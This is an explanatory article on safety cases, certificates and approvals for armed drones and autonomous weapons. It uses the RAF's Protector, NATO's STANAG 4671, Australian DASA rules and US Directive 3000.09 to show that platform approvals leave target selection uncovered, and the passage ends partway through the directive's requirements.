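# Safety cases for armed autonomous systems: what a platform certificate covers and what it leaves open

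## What is a safety case, and what is being certified?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Armed forces use safety cases, along with certificates and operating permissions, when deciding whether an aircraft, ship or ground vehicle may enter service. Most of this work concerns accidents, such as engine failures, collisions and unintended bomb releases. Armed autonomous systems, which can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, can also cause harm by attacking the wrong target even when every part works as designed.

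Whether an official approval covers that second kind of harm depends on what the officials approved, which the word "certified" alone doesn't specify. British defence policy has the most useful vocabulary for making this clear, largely because Britain publishes so much of its policy.

### Claim, argument, evidence

In the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the guidance for British equipment teams, a safety case has to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it has to show that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. An invented example fits in three lines:

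- Claim: the aircraft will not release a bomb in flight unless the crew commands it.
- Argument: release needs two separate electrical signals, and no single fault can produce both.
- Evidence: the wiring drawings, an analysis of each possible fault, and the results of tests on a ground rig.

The drawings and test results prove little without an argument that explains why a rig in a hangar can stand in for a wing at altitude, and why two signals are enough. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, puts this argument first. Its *RA 1205* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the military register except some categories of drone. Under that rule, an argument without evidence is unfounded, and no amount of evidence means anything without an argument. The regulator concedes that in practice the evidence often comes first. Its 2019 notice, *Implementation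 of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, calls the result an "apologetic" safety case, which people start after the design is final and build from whatever evidence exists.

Arguments also vary in strength. The Ministry of Defence prefers deductive arguments, whose conclusions follow necessarily from the evidence, then inductive arguments, whose conclusions go beyond the evidence, and lastly appeals to expert judgement or custom. The two-signal argument is close to deductive if the drawings are right. An argument that software will recognise a tank next month because it recognised tanks in last month's trials is inductive, and its strength depends on how closely next month's conditions resemble those of the trials.

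The example also depends on the unstated assumptions that ground crews maintain the wiring as the manual prescribes, that no nearby radar is powerful enough to induce a stray current, and that "the crew" means trained people who release bombs only when they have a reason to. If a targeting computer replaces the crew, the drawings are still accurate, the fault analysis still holds, and the claim is still true with "computer" in place of "crew". But the claim is much less reassuring, because safety also depended heavily on the crew's judgement, which nobody had written into the argument.

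This is why the context and assumptions matter as much as the conclusion. Under the Ministry's guidance, the strength of a safety claim depends on how realistic its assumptions are, and people with direct knowledge of the subject should agree any assumption that evidence cannot replace. They should also keep looking for evidence that would refute the case.

One type of aircraft can need several safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority contrasts front-line service, where any qualified crew may fly the aircraft anywhere in the world in poor weather, with development flying, which has its own context and usually needs a different argument. Much of the evidence is common to both. Saying that an aircraft has a safety case is therefore incomplete without specifying what the aircraft will be doing and where.

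### Certificates and permissions

A certificate is narrower than a safety case. Under *DASR 21*, the design rules of Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), certification means recognising that a product, organisation or person complies with the applicable airworthiness requirements, and then declaring it. For a whole aircraft design, those requirements are listed in the type certification basis. The designer shows by analysis, tests and other means that the design meets them, and the authority then issues a military type certificate, as DASA's *Chapter 7 Initial and Continued Airworthiness* sets out.

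A type certificate covers only the requirements on its list. If none of them concerns telling a tank from a tractor, the certificate doesn't show whether the system can do so, however rigorous the testing was.

Permission to operate is also separate. The British services call theirs the release to service, which authorises the operation of a military aircraft in service, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1305*. It also records the configuration in which crews may fly the aircraft and the limits they must observe, which *RA 1300* (2014) covers. Certification must come first, an order already set out in *RA 5810 Issue 8*, an older edition of the British rule on type certificates.

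A certificate records compliance with a code, a safety case sets out the argument about whether a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a permission allows someone to go ahead with that use. The Ministry of Defence tells its teams to include certificates in the safety case as evidence. A safety case may properly conclude that the system is not safe enough, and a named person then decides whether to use it anyway. The Ministry treats compliance as evidence of good practice, and the project remains responsible even with a regulator's approval.

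### The duty holder and "as low as reasonably practicable"

That named person is the duty holder, who in British defence must accept or refuse a risk to life and is personally and legally accountable for that choice. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* sets up three levels in each service: the service chief at the top, then a two-star officer who owns the safety case for each type of aircraft, then usually a station commander. Duty holders must stop routine flying if they find a risk they cannot show to be acceptable. Senior officials may overrule a duty holder's objection over the budget, but they cannot make the duty holder accept the resulting risk. The ordinary chain of command must not try to influence these decisions. The regulator hopes this arrangement will produce "a degree of beneficial tension" between safety and getting the job done.

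A risk has to pass two tests, the better known of which is that it must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210*, a risk reaches that level when the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction gained. A duty holder therefore cannot reject a safety measure just because its burden equals its benefit, and the greater the risk, the greater the disproportion must be. The duty holder can support an ALARP claim by citing recognised good practice or by reasoning from first principles. A cost-benefit calculation can support that reasoning but is not enough on its own.

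The other test is whether the remaining risk is tolerable, meaning worth taking for the expected benefit. A risk can be as low as anyone can reasonably make it and still not be worth taking for a routine exercise, though it might be tolerable in a war. Only a court can decide definitively whether a duty holder judged either test correctly, and it does so after an accident.

To decide which duty holder owns a risk, the Authority grades it on a four-by-four grid of severity against likelihood. The worst severity, "catastrophic", means three or more deaths among defence employees engaged in the activity, or the death of one member of the public. If a catastrophic outcome is likely at least once in ten years, but not every year, the risk counts as high and belongs to the two-star officer. If it is likely every year, the risk belongs to the service chief. The categories fit accidents well but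 have no separate entry for people in a target area.

The Military Aviation Authority also limits the duty holder's responsibility to operating risks that do not arise from hostile action and that fall within the operating limits defined in the safety case. The operational commander decides how to use the aircraft on operations, within the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and orders from above. This division is sensible for a crewed bomber but awkward for targeting software. If the software selects a bus as a target, the deaths do not arise from hostile action, and duty holders owe a duty of care to members of the public whom their operations affect. But choosing targets has always been the commander's responsibility. *RA 1020* does not assign this risk by name, and one can argue that it belongs to either the duty holder or the commander.

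### The platform, the targeting function and the steps of an attack

The platform is the vehicle that carries the weapon, with its structure, propulsion, controls and communication links. The targeting function is the hardware, software and people that find, identify and select what the weapon will hit. On older aircraft, the crew did much of the targeting, so engineers had little of it to certify. The armed services trained and briefed the crew and held them to account.

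The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the steps of an attack in its 2016 definition of an autonomous weapon. The weapon system searches for or detects an object, identifies it, tracks it, selects it and attacks it. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares this definition with eleven other official ones. The table shows who may perform each step of the attack under three arrangements.

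| Step | Question it answers | Crew on board | Remote operator | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | Crew, with sensors | Operator over a link, often with software prompts | Software |
| Identify | What is it? | Crew | Operator; software may suggest a label | Software |
| Track | Where is it now? | Crew or software | Operator or software | Software |
| Select | Is this the one to attack? | Crew, under orders | Operator, under orders | Software, within limits that people set beforehand |
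| Attack | When does the weapon go? | Crew | Operator, by a command over the link | Software |

Real systems often divide these steps between people and software. Software may detect and track while a person identifies and selects, or software may propose a selection for a person to approve. People hand over tracking most readily, and tracking errors are often visible on a screen. Identification and selection are harder to hand over because a mistake can go unnoticed until someone inspects the wreckage.

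### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Remote control means that the person operating the machine is somewhere else. The crew of the Royal Air Force's Protector aircraft, for example, work from the ground, but that alone does not leave any decision to software. Automation and autonomy refer to what the machine does without a person, and both terms are used inconsistently.

NATO calls a system automated if it follows fixed rules to a predictable outcome, and autonomous if it pursues a goal within set limits, which it may do in ways that nobody can fully predict. A safety case can rely more on deduction when the system follows fixed rules. The ICRC instead defines autonomy by whether a human intervenes in selecting and attacking targets, so a gun that fires by a fixed rule at anything approaching above a certain speed is automated under NATO's definition but autonomous under the ICRC's.

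*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no universally accepted definition of an autonomous weapon system. The definition it finds cited most often comes from the 2023 US directive on the subject, which covers systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This is the most practical definition for a safety assessor because it depends on who performs which step, and the assessor can apply it without deciding whether machines understand anything.

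Several governments define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Suppose a drone patrols a marked area and picks its own targets there, while a person at base can call it back at any time. It is an autonomous weapon by the American and ICRC tests. France's 2016 definition would exclude it because a person supervises it, and the definition requires a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command. China's 2018 definition would also exclude it, because someone can still stop it. The Dutch definition would exclude it if the recall works after the attack has begun. The British definition of 2018 required a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction", which the drone does not. Under Norway's definition, the answer might depend on the size of the area, because Norway excludes highly automatic weapons already in use within tight limits of space and time.

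Taddeo and Blanchard object that definitions like the French and British ones describe machines that do not exist and fail to cover those now in development. This matters for safety too, because a ministry can truthfully deny having any autonomous weapons, by its own definition, while software performs every step in the table. Israel has objected to saying that weapons "decide" anything, since humans always decide to use them. That is fair as a statement about responsibility, but it does not help an engineer who needs to know how often the software will pick the wrong vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues add that autonomy comes in degrees and can differ from function to function, so the useful question about a given system is which steps the software performs, and under what limits.

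### Two claims that sound alike

The claim that an aircraft will not crash or drop a bomb by accident is about the platform and its weapon-release equipment. Engineers can break this claim into hazards and look for the fault that could cause each one. They use familiar evidence, including strength tests, fault analyses, maintenance records and hours flown. This evidence depends little on what is on the ground below.

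"It will attack only what it should" is a claim about the targeting function in a particular place, against a particular opponent. Engineers cannot define "should" by themselves, because the law and the commander's intention determine what it means. A wrong engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not intend or that the law does not permit. Supporting the claim requires evidence of how often the targeting function confuses a lawful target with something else, in the weather and clutter where the force will use it and against people trying to fool it. It also requires evidence of what the function does when the information it has is unclear, and of whether the people who set its limits understood them.

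Some evidence supports both claims, since a failed sensor can bring down an aircraft or cause it to misidentify a target. Most evidence supports only one. For example, ten thousand faultless tests of the bomb release show that the bomb will leave the aircraft when the computer commands it, but not that the computer will choose the right target.

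## What does a platform clearance cover?

The Royal Air Force's Protector RG Mk1, the British version of the American MQ-9B, is a large armed drone flown by a crew on the ground. The Military Aviation Authority issued it a military type certificate on 29 April 2025. Nearly fourteen months later, engineers finished separate tests on whether it could safely carry and release its weapons. Protector is a good example because the gap between those dates makes it fairly easy to tell which evidence supports which approval.

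### What the engineers showed

Most of what is public about the certificate comes from the manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI). According to GA-ASI's *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025), the company spent 11 years and more than $500 million developing a drone that meets *STANAG 4671*, NATO's airworthiness code for uncrewed aircraft. It built three aircraft for flight tests. On the ground, it loaded a complete airframe to its ultimate loads, the highest it must bear without breaking. It also simulated 120,000 flight hours of wear on a full-scale airframe, three times the 40,000-hour life it assumes for the aircraft. The margin matters because airframes built from the same drawings crack after different numbers of flight hours.

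Other tests covered bird strikes, hail and the conditions that onboard equipment has to survive. The aircraft is also protected against lightning, fire and ice, which GA-ASI describes as unusual in large drones. The engineers wrote more than 140,000 pages of technical data to show compliance.

The flight-critical software, whose failure could bring the aircraft down, follows the civil aviation standard DO-178C, and the related electronics follow its hardware counterpart, DO-254. Both standards require developers to show that the product does what its written requirements specify, with more checking where a failure would be worse.

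All this supports the finding that GA-ASI advertises most prominently, which is that Protector may fly without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas. That finding addresses the danger of a heavy aircraft falling on a town.

The manufacturer, GA-ASI, also says that mission software is "rigidly separated" from flight-critical software, as quoted by Jennings (2025) in *Protector receives Military Type Certification ahead of entry into UK service*, published by the defence publisher Janes. Mission software usually means the programs that run the cameras, radar and weapons, not those that keep the aircraft in the air. The authority presumably examined the separation, since the evidence about the flight software depends on it, but the public description is one sentence long.

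### What the authority certifies

Under the issue of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5810* in force in April 2025, a military type certificate confirms that an approved organisation designed the aircraft and that the aircraft meets the certification basis agreed for its type. If the aircraft cannot meet a requirement literally, the authority may accept another way of reaching an equivalent level of safety.

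NATO's code is therefore only the starting point. Britain's default requirements are in its own Defence Standard 00-970, and a project needs the authority's formal approval to use anything else. The authority can also approve "special conditions" where the chosen code has no adequate standard for a novel feature, or where it assumes a different use from the one the armed forces intend. The European Defence Agency's *EMACC Guidebook* likewise describes military certification bases as tailored to each type's design, roles and missions. Protector's certificate may therefore include weapons requirements that are not in NATO's code. The published accounts list none, but the certificate's full terms cannot be inferred from the code.

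Those terms could arguably extend to the choice of target. An application for a certificate has to describe the aircraft's intended use. The official who will hold the certificate, in Protector's case Group Captain Neil Venables at the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation, must also declare that nobody has identified a feature that may make the aircraft unsafe for that use. The Royal Air Force lists strike operations among Protector's roles, and an aircraft that repeatedly bombs the wrong buildings is hard to call safe for that use.

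The rule doesn't really support this reading, though. The authority certifies a type design, which consists of drawings, specifications, materials, manufacturing processes and airworthiness limits. None of these includes a crew's decision to attack a building. The argument would be stronger if software made the decision, because software has a specification. But the authority would still need a target-selection requirement to judge that specification against, and NATO's code doesn't contain one.

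### What NATO's code leaves out

STANAG 4671 applies to fixed-wing military drones that weigh between 150 and 20,000 kilograms and regularly share airspace with other aircraft. NATO derived it from the European civil rules for small aeroplanes and aimed for a comparable minimum level of airworthiness. Those civil rules contained little about dropping bombs, because small civil aeroplanes don't carry them.

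NATO has issued three editions, in 2009, 2017 and 2019. For Protector, GA-ASI cites Edition 2, which corresponds to NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2017). The exclusions in the table appear in all three editions, including the current one, NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019). The right-hand column illustrates each exclusion.

| Outside the code | Example for an armed drone |
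|---|---|
| Operation of the payload, except where it could endanger the aircraft | A camera that overheats and starts a fire is covered. A camera that shows a blurred image of a van is not. |
| Carriage and release of weapons | A missile that sticks on its rail |
| Flight that is not predetermined, or actions that the crew cannot predict | An aircraft that chooses its own route to follow a target |
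| Competence, training and licensing of the crew | The judgement of the people who decide to attack |
| The type of operation | Whether the aircraft is out to photograph a town or to bomb it |
| Security of the control link against deliberate interference | An opponent who jams the link or sends false commands |

NATO expects the national authority to approve the omitted subjects in other ways and to add technical conditions where necessary, so their omission does not mean they are unimportant. For example, the code also leaves out the integration of drones with other air traffic. Four months after Protector was certified as fit to fly over cities, the civil regulator, the Ministry of Defence and the air traffic control company NATS were still working out how to integrate it into Britain's controlled airspace, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems*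 (2025).

The payload exclusion bears most directly on targeting. On a surveillance and strike aircraft, the payload includes the sensors that the crew uses to find and identify targets. The code covers a sensor's weight, heat, wiring and radio emissions, which can damage the aircraft, but not the accuracy of the picture on the operator's screen, because a wrong picture does not damage the aircraft.

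The code's definition of the worst kind of failure follows the same logic. In Edition 1, NATO calls a failure catastrophic if it leads at least to uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone, or if it could kill the drone's crew or ground staff. Suppose a drone under perfect control bombs a school. The drone doesn't crash and its crew and ground staff are unhurt, so this is not a catastrophic failure under the code's definition, however many people die in the school.

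### Keeping flight and weapons apart

The code leaves out weapons, but an authority can still certify an armed aircraft under a clause in Edition 1. The drone may have "special military modes" that would make it less safe than the code requires, as long as those modes, while inactive, are robustly segregated from the basic aircraft. NATO gives the arming and release of weapons as an example.

Weapon-release equipment can endanger the aircraft when it is on, but when it is off, and if the segregation holds, it cannot send power, data or commands to anything that keeps the aircraft flying. The evidence about flight safety therefore still applies with the equipment on board, and the authority can certify the aircraft without finding that the weapon mode is safe.

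The clause covers the equipment only "while inactive", so it doesn't deal with what happens once the crew turns it on. A neighbouring passage on military requirements covers that case. If meeting such a requirement reduces safety below the code's level, the authority is to impose operating restrictions. If restrictions cannot solve the problem, the certificate has to identify it, and the country concerned has to assess and accept the risk under its own procedures.

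It is less certain whether the segregation clause applied to Protector, because Edition 1 was two editions old by 2025. DASA's *Certified Category UAS*, a chapter of the Australian authority's design manual written for Edition 3, repeats the passage on operating restrictions almost word for word, which is some indirect evidence that NATO kept the general approach. DASA doesn't mention the segregation clause, however. The clause is best read as a clear statement of how the code's drafters first approached the problem, and there is too little evidence to cite it as a term of Protector's certificate.

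GA-ASI's separation of mission and flight software applies a similar idea to programs that run at the same time. Engineers usually separate the two by running them on different computers, or by giving each a protected share of one computer's memory and processing time, with a narrow and closely checked channel between them. GA-ASI doesn't say which method it used. Either way, the engineers have to show that the flight controls keep working normally if the mission software crashes, floods the channel with data or tries to use more than its share of memory.

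A platform clearance doesn't require developers to show that the mission software gives correct answers. A program that labelled every vehicle a tank would pass the clearance's test for mission software, as long as it didn't disturb the flight controls.

This separation is good engineering, not a loophole. Without it, every new camera display could force engineers to re-examine the flight controls, and the armed forces would either stop improving their sensors or start doing the checks less thoroughly. But the separation also lets the authority certify the aircraft without judging the mission software, so the better it works, the less anyone can learn about that software from the certificate.

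The boundary also becomes harder to keep when mission software starts to steer the aircraft. The Edition 1 glossary uses "autonomous" for predefined processes that run without the crew starting them or intervening. A drone that loses its control link and flies a pre-programmed route home is autonomous in that sense, and the crew knows in advance what it will do. The crew cannot predict where a drone will go if it follows a moving truck and works out its own route, and that kind of flight falls outside the code. Software that selects a target and then manoeuvres to attack it could therefore raise an airworthiness question, though only about the manoeuvring.

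### The weapons clearance

British rules treat weapons as additions to an aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1340* puts them in the category "Equipment Not Basic to the Air System", along with items such as aircrew equipment and other releasable stores. The aircraft's safety case and release to service must still include them. The Authority applies the release's limits in all conditions "from peacetime training to war".

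The evidence for a bomb or missile goes into a document called the air launched weapon release. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1350*, the team responsible for the weapon writes it, and the official responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness accepts or rejects it. Each weapon has one such document, with a separate part for each type of aircraft that carries it, because a bomb that falls cleanly from one aircraft may tumble into the tail of another. The range of speeds and heights at which a crew may release a weapon can be much narrower than the range at which the aircraft may fly.

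The document covers carriage, release and jettison (getting rid of a weapon in an emergency). It also links the aircraft's safety case to the weapon's, which follows the weapon from manufacture to target or disposal. The document's limits and clearances apply only while the weapon is on the aircraft and until it reaches a safe separation distance, which the authority says is "not all the way to target". Safe separation is the distance beyond which the hazard from a working weapon is acceptable for the people and the aircraft that launched it. The definition does not cover people near the target, who are by design well inside the danger area.

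Protector's weapons went through this kind of testing in southern California. GA-ASI (2026) announced that the tests ended on 18 June 2026 and qualified the Paveway IV guided bomb and the Brimstone 3 missile for launch from the aircraft. The company led the work, with the Ministry of Defence's approval, and reports that it met all the requirements for certifying the safe carriage and release of weapons. The Royal Air Force's programme director, Group Captain Rob Evans, described it as "safe-separation weapons testing".

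Neither description mentions target identification, and neither needed to, since the tests were about whether the weapons would stay on the aircraft until someone released them and then leave without hitting it. The April 2025 certificate cannot have relied on the completed results, because the manufacturer still had more than a year of weapons work to do when officials declared Protector fit to fly over towns.

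### What remains after both approvals

Suppose a Protector circles a town in a war zone with a Paveway IV under its wing, and the crew decides to bomb a warehouse. The type certificate covers the aircraft's wing, engine and flight controls. The weapons clearance covers whether the bomb stays attached to the aircraft until the crew releases it and then falls clear of it. Soon after release, the bomb passes the safe separation distance, and the limits in the clearance no longer apply.

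The bomb may still miss the warehouse, perhaps because its guidance fails, or it may hit exactly where the crew aimed and the warehouse turns out to be a shelter full of families. In the second case, the aircraft and the bomb have both worked, and an investigator could recheck the 140,000 pages and every release test without finding a mistake.

Protector's crew, not its software, decides whether to attack. Shephard Media's *UK RAF's Protector programme hits new milestones, more aircraft expected this year* reports that 31 Squadron pilots the aircraft remotely from RAF Waddington in eastern England. The Air Force relies on the crew to identify the target, check it against their orders and hold back if they are unsure. Neither equipment approval covers that judgement, and the legal and policy approvals for the weapon's use are separate from both.

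The government makes a similar distinction. When a member of parliament asked about the programme's progress in 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard said the air vehicles "are but one part of the air system", according to the UK Defence Journal. He listed crew training and competence in role among the things still needed before the force could declare milestones. The same report notes that the Air Force had already used Protector operationally before declaring its initial operating capability, the point at which a force considers new equipment ready for basic service. Protector had a type certificate by then, but the certificate did not show how ready the crews were.

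As Protector now operates, trained people decide what its approvals leave open, using judgement that they can't reduce to explicit criteria. Neither approval provides a substitute for that judgement if those people are removed. Targeting software would most naturally run on the mission side of the separation, which the flight evidence doesn't cover. Whether installing it would reopen the existing approvals depends on the rules for design changes.

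### Australia's extra requirements

Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) has examined more closely what happens when the person controlling an armed aircraft is not on board. DASA accepts Edition 3 of the NATO code for large drones, but only with additions. In about 2021, it noted that designers and authorities had not yet used the code much, so the code lacked a proven safety record. DASA's own chapter covers aircraft that fly autonomously as well as remotely piloted ones.

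Many of the additions start from a simple observation. On a crewed aircraft, the pilot is an unwritten safety device. A pilot may see that a bomb has stuck halfway off its rack, or feel the thump when one falls off without a command. A remote crew sees only what the sensors and the data link deliver, possibly late or corrupted. DASA therefore does not let designers count on anything that a pilot on board would normally notice or do. It asks them to consider:

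- extra independent safety interlocks on weapon release, in case the link drops out, lags or corrupts a command
- weapons that go to a predetermined safe state when the aircraft loses its link
- protection against corrupted data arming a weapon by accident
- a way to make an armed weapon safe again when the link is unreliable
- reliable information for the remote pilot about whether each weapon is armed, safe or stuck

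DASA labels the overall requirement, that the safety programme for a drone with releasable stores must account for the missing pilot, as "Essential".

The manual then covers, more candidly than most documents of its kind, what happens after the weapon has left the aircraft. DASA acknowledges that poor targeting endangers the public near the weapon's flight path and around the target. It wants drones to target as effectively as crewed aircraft do, and asks designers to consider unreliable links, low-integrity satellite positioning and the lack of a pilot who can look out of the window. It labels this requirement a "Capability Design Requirement" rather than "Essential".

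Elsewhere in the chapter, DASA lets the capability manager, the person responsible for what the aircraft can do for the force, decide whether to fit collision-avoidance equipment. For capability reasons, commanders may also choose an emergency beacon to help recover a crashed drone, but it is not an airworthiness requirement. If the label has the same meaning here, accurate targeting is mainly a matter of how well the aircraft does its job.

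There is a reasonable case for this, because airworthiness engineers know about structures, software and electrical faults but have no special knowledge of what an enemy command post looks like. If a bomb lands in an empty field instead of on a bunker, that is a performance problem. But DASA's own explanation is about members of the public. A hazard to bystanders is just as serious when the people who manage it are also responsible for performance, and those people also have to weigh cost, delivery dates and how many targets the aircraft can attack.

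The requirement also covers less than the word "targeting" suggests. It concerns timely and accurate targeting, and its examples are about getting a weapon to the intended place despite bad data. A drone that always struck within a metre of the chosen point could satisfy it, even if whoever chose the point had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher.

DASA's treatment of unpredictable flight has the same limit. A designer who wants a drone to choose its own manoeuvres must propose extra requirements for approval, a step DASA labels "Essential". These need only cover aspects that directly affect airworthiness. If a drone chases a truck through a valley, the designer has to show that it will not fly into the hillside or another aircraft, but does not have to show that it is chasing the right truck.

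### The Blue UAS list

In the United States, an armed drone can also receive a clearance that does not cover whether it flies or hits targets safely. The Pentagon has put the Cerberus MI, a drone by the Australian company Skyborne Technologies, on its Blue UAS Cleared List. The 18-kilogram drone carries a 12-gauge shotgun, which operators can swap for a 40-millimetre grenade launcher. According to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants to buy an Australian-made 'kamikaze' suicide drone*, it uses artificial intelligence to combine information from several sensors, while human operators control decisions to engage.

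The Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers the Pentagon's contracts, approved the listing after examining the drone's cybersecurity, supply chain and exposure to foreign influence. Eligible American agencies can now buy the drone without an individual exception to procurement policy. TechRadar points out that the listing doesn't mean anyone has ordered one.

The Blue UAS listing covers almost the reverse of what Protector's certificate covers. NATO's code, STANAG 4671, covers in great detail whether the aircraft will stay in the air, but leaves out cybersecurity and deliberate interference with the control link. It would not normally apply to the Cerberus, which weighs about an eighth of the code's minimum weight. The reported checks for the Blue UAS list cover hostile code and suspect components, but not fatigue, flight controls or weapon release. Other American officials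 may well test those things before a unit uses the drone, but the listing is not evidence that they have.

TechRadar accurately sums up the listing as Pentagon approval of a shotgun-armed drone. The listing is useful to a buyer worried about foreign components, but it doesn't establish whether the operator, helped by the drone's software, can tell a bystander near the target from a combatant at 300 metres.

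## Who approves how the weapon is used?

An armed drone that flies and releases its weapons safely needs several more approvals before anyone may use it in a war. Officials give some of these years before the weapon reaches a unit, and a commander gives the last on the day of the attack. The table lists the main approvals in British and American practice.

| Approval | Subject and timing | Question | Main evidence | Who signs | What the signatories assume |
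|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon safety board | Explosives, fuze and firing controls, during development and before service | Could it explode or fire without a command? | Fire, drop and impact tests; fault analyses | The board advises; programme officials accept the remaining risk | Whoever gives the command has a good reason |
| Legal weapons review | The weapon and its intended use, during development or purchase | Would the law forbid its use in some or all circumstances? | Specifications, test results, planned methods of use | Government or military lawyers | The test data are right, and commanders will obey the law in each attack |
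| Directive 3000.09 review (US) | An autonomous weapon's design, testing and doctrine, before development and again before fielding | Can people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force? | Realistic tests, the legal review, training plans | Three senior Pentagon officials at each stage | Units will use it in the conditions for which it was designed |
| JSP 936 (UK) | AI in any defence system, throughout its life | Is it dependable, and does it fit the ministry's ethical principles? | Ethical risk assessments; records of data and testing | The project's senior owner, or more senior people for the gravest risks | Safety regulators and lawyers carry out their own reviews |
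| Crew training | The people, before they take up the job and at intervals afterwards | Can this person use the equipment competently? | Courses, examinations, exercises | The training authority, then the commanding officer | The equipment behaves as the manual describes |
| Rules of engagement and targeting procedure | A proposed attack, before and during an operation | May we attack this, now, with this weapon? | Intelligence, estimates of civilian harm, legal advice | The commander | The weapon will do what its specification says |

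The last column shows a roughly circular chain of reliance. Lawyers rely on commanders to use the weapon lawfully, commanders rely on the specification, and the engineers behind the specification rely on trained crews to know when to hold fire. The chain is only as reliable as the crew's judgement, which targeting software can remove from the process.

### Weapon safety boards

The US Navy has a Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, and Britain has a similar panel for ordnance. Both deal with munitions that might explode in a magazine fire and fuzes that might arm too early. Fuze standards generally require at least two independent safety features. For example, a shell's fuze may not arm until it has sensed both the shock of firing and the spin of flight.

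Boards also examine software that controls arming or firing, where the classic hazard is an unintended firing signal. A targeting program that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier sends a valid signal with every interlock satisfied. A board can also treat that error as a hazard, but its members would need to know which objects the program confuses, and neither fire tests nor fuze analyses provide that information.

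In September 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered faster approvals for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that once a safety review has covered a system for a particular use case, the services may not repeat it unless an important change has brought a new risk. Each service must also use the others' existing test results and clearances to speed up its own decisions. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while longer-term paperwork continues. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version of the order in November.

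Sharing reviews makes sense for a warhead because it burns the same way wherever a unit stores it. For a counter-drone gun that picks its own targets, whether sharing makes sense depends largely on how broadly officials interpret "use case". A base in empty desert and a base beside a civilian airfield both need defending against small drones, but light aircraft pass over only the second. The department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the configuration must also match. That requirement covers differences in the gun but not in its surroundings. The memo doesn't change the rules on operational use, so the local commander still has to notice that light aircraft fly there.

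### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target.

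Lawyers who review a weapon judge it by its normal, expected use. A rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it, because the soldier is responsible for that choice. This division of responsibility is harder to maintain for an autonomous weapon. If software distinguishes fighters from farmers, part of the soldier's legal duty depends on how well the weapon works, and the lawyer has to judge whether it works well enough. To do that, the lawyer needs error rates from engineers for conditions like those of the planned use.

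Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only at sea and away from shipping lanes. Such a condition may be the most useful thing in the review, but somebody else has to apply it, perhaps ten years later. Short deadlines could also be a problem. Hegseth's memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within about 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. That is probably plenty of time for a net launcher, but for software that recognises targets, the deadline may pressure lawyers to decide that they already have enough information.

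The reviewers have no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. States mainly discuss such a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Their Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

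Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The eventual wording could change what a weapons review has to establish. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, along with those that directly target people. Under such a ban, a reviewer would have to decide how predictable a weapon must be. Until then, the general law applies, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists its main duties: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take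 feasible precautions. These duties apply to particular attacks, so a lawyer who reviews a weapon before purchase can ask whether its users will be able to meet them, but cannot meet them on the users' behalf.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, comes closer than the other approvals to covering the choice of target. It requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, points out that this falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners seek. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level of judgement can vary with the weapon and the setting.

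Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place. Among other things, the Pentagon expects:

- tests under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures
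- a weapon that completes its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator for more input
- a design that makes unintended engagements unlikely and limits the damage from them
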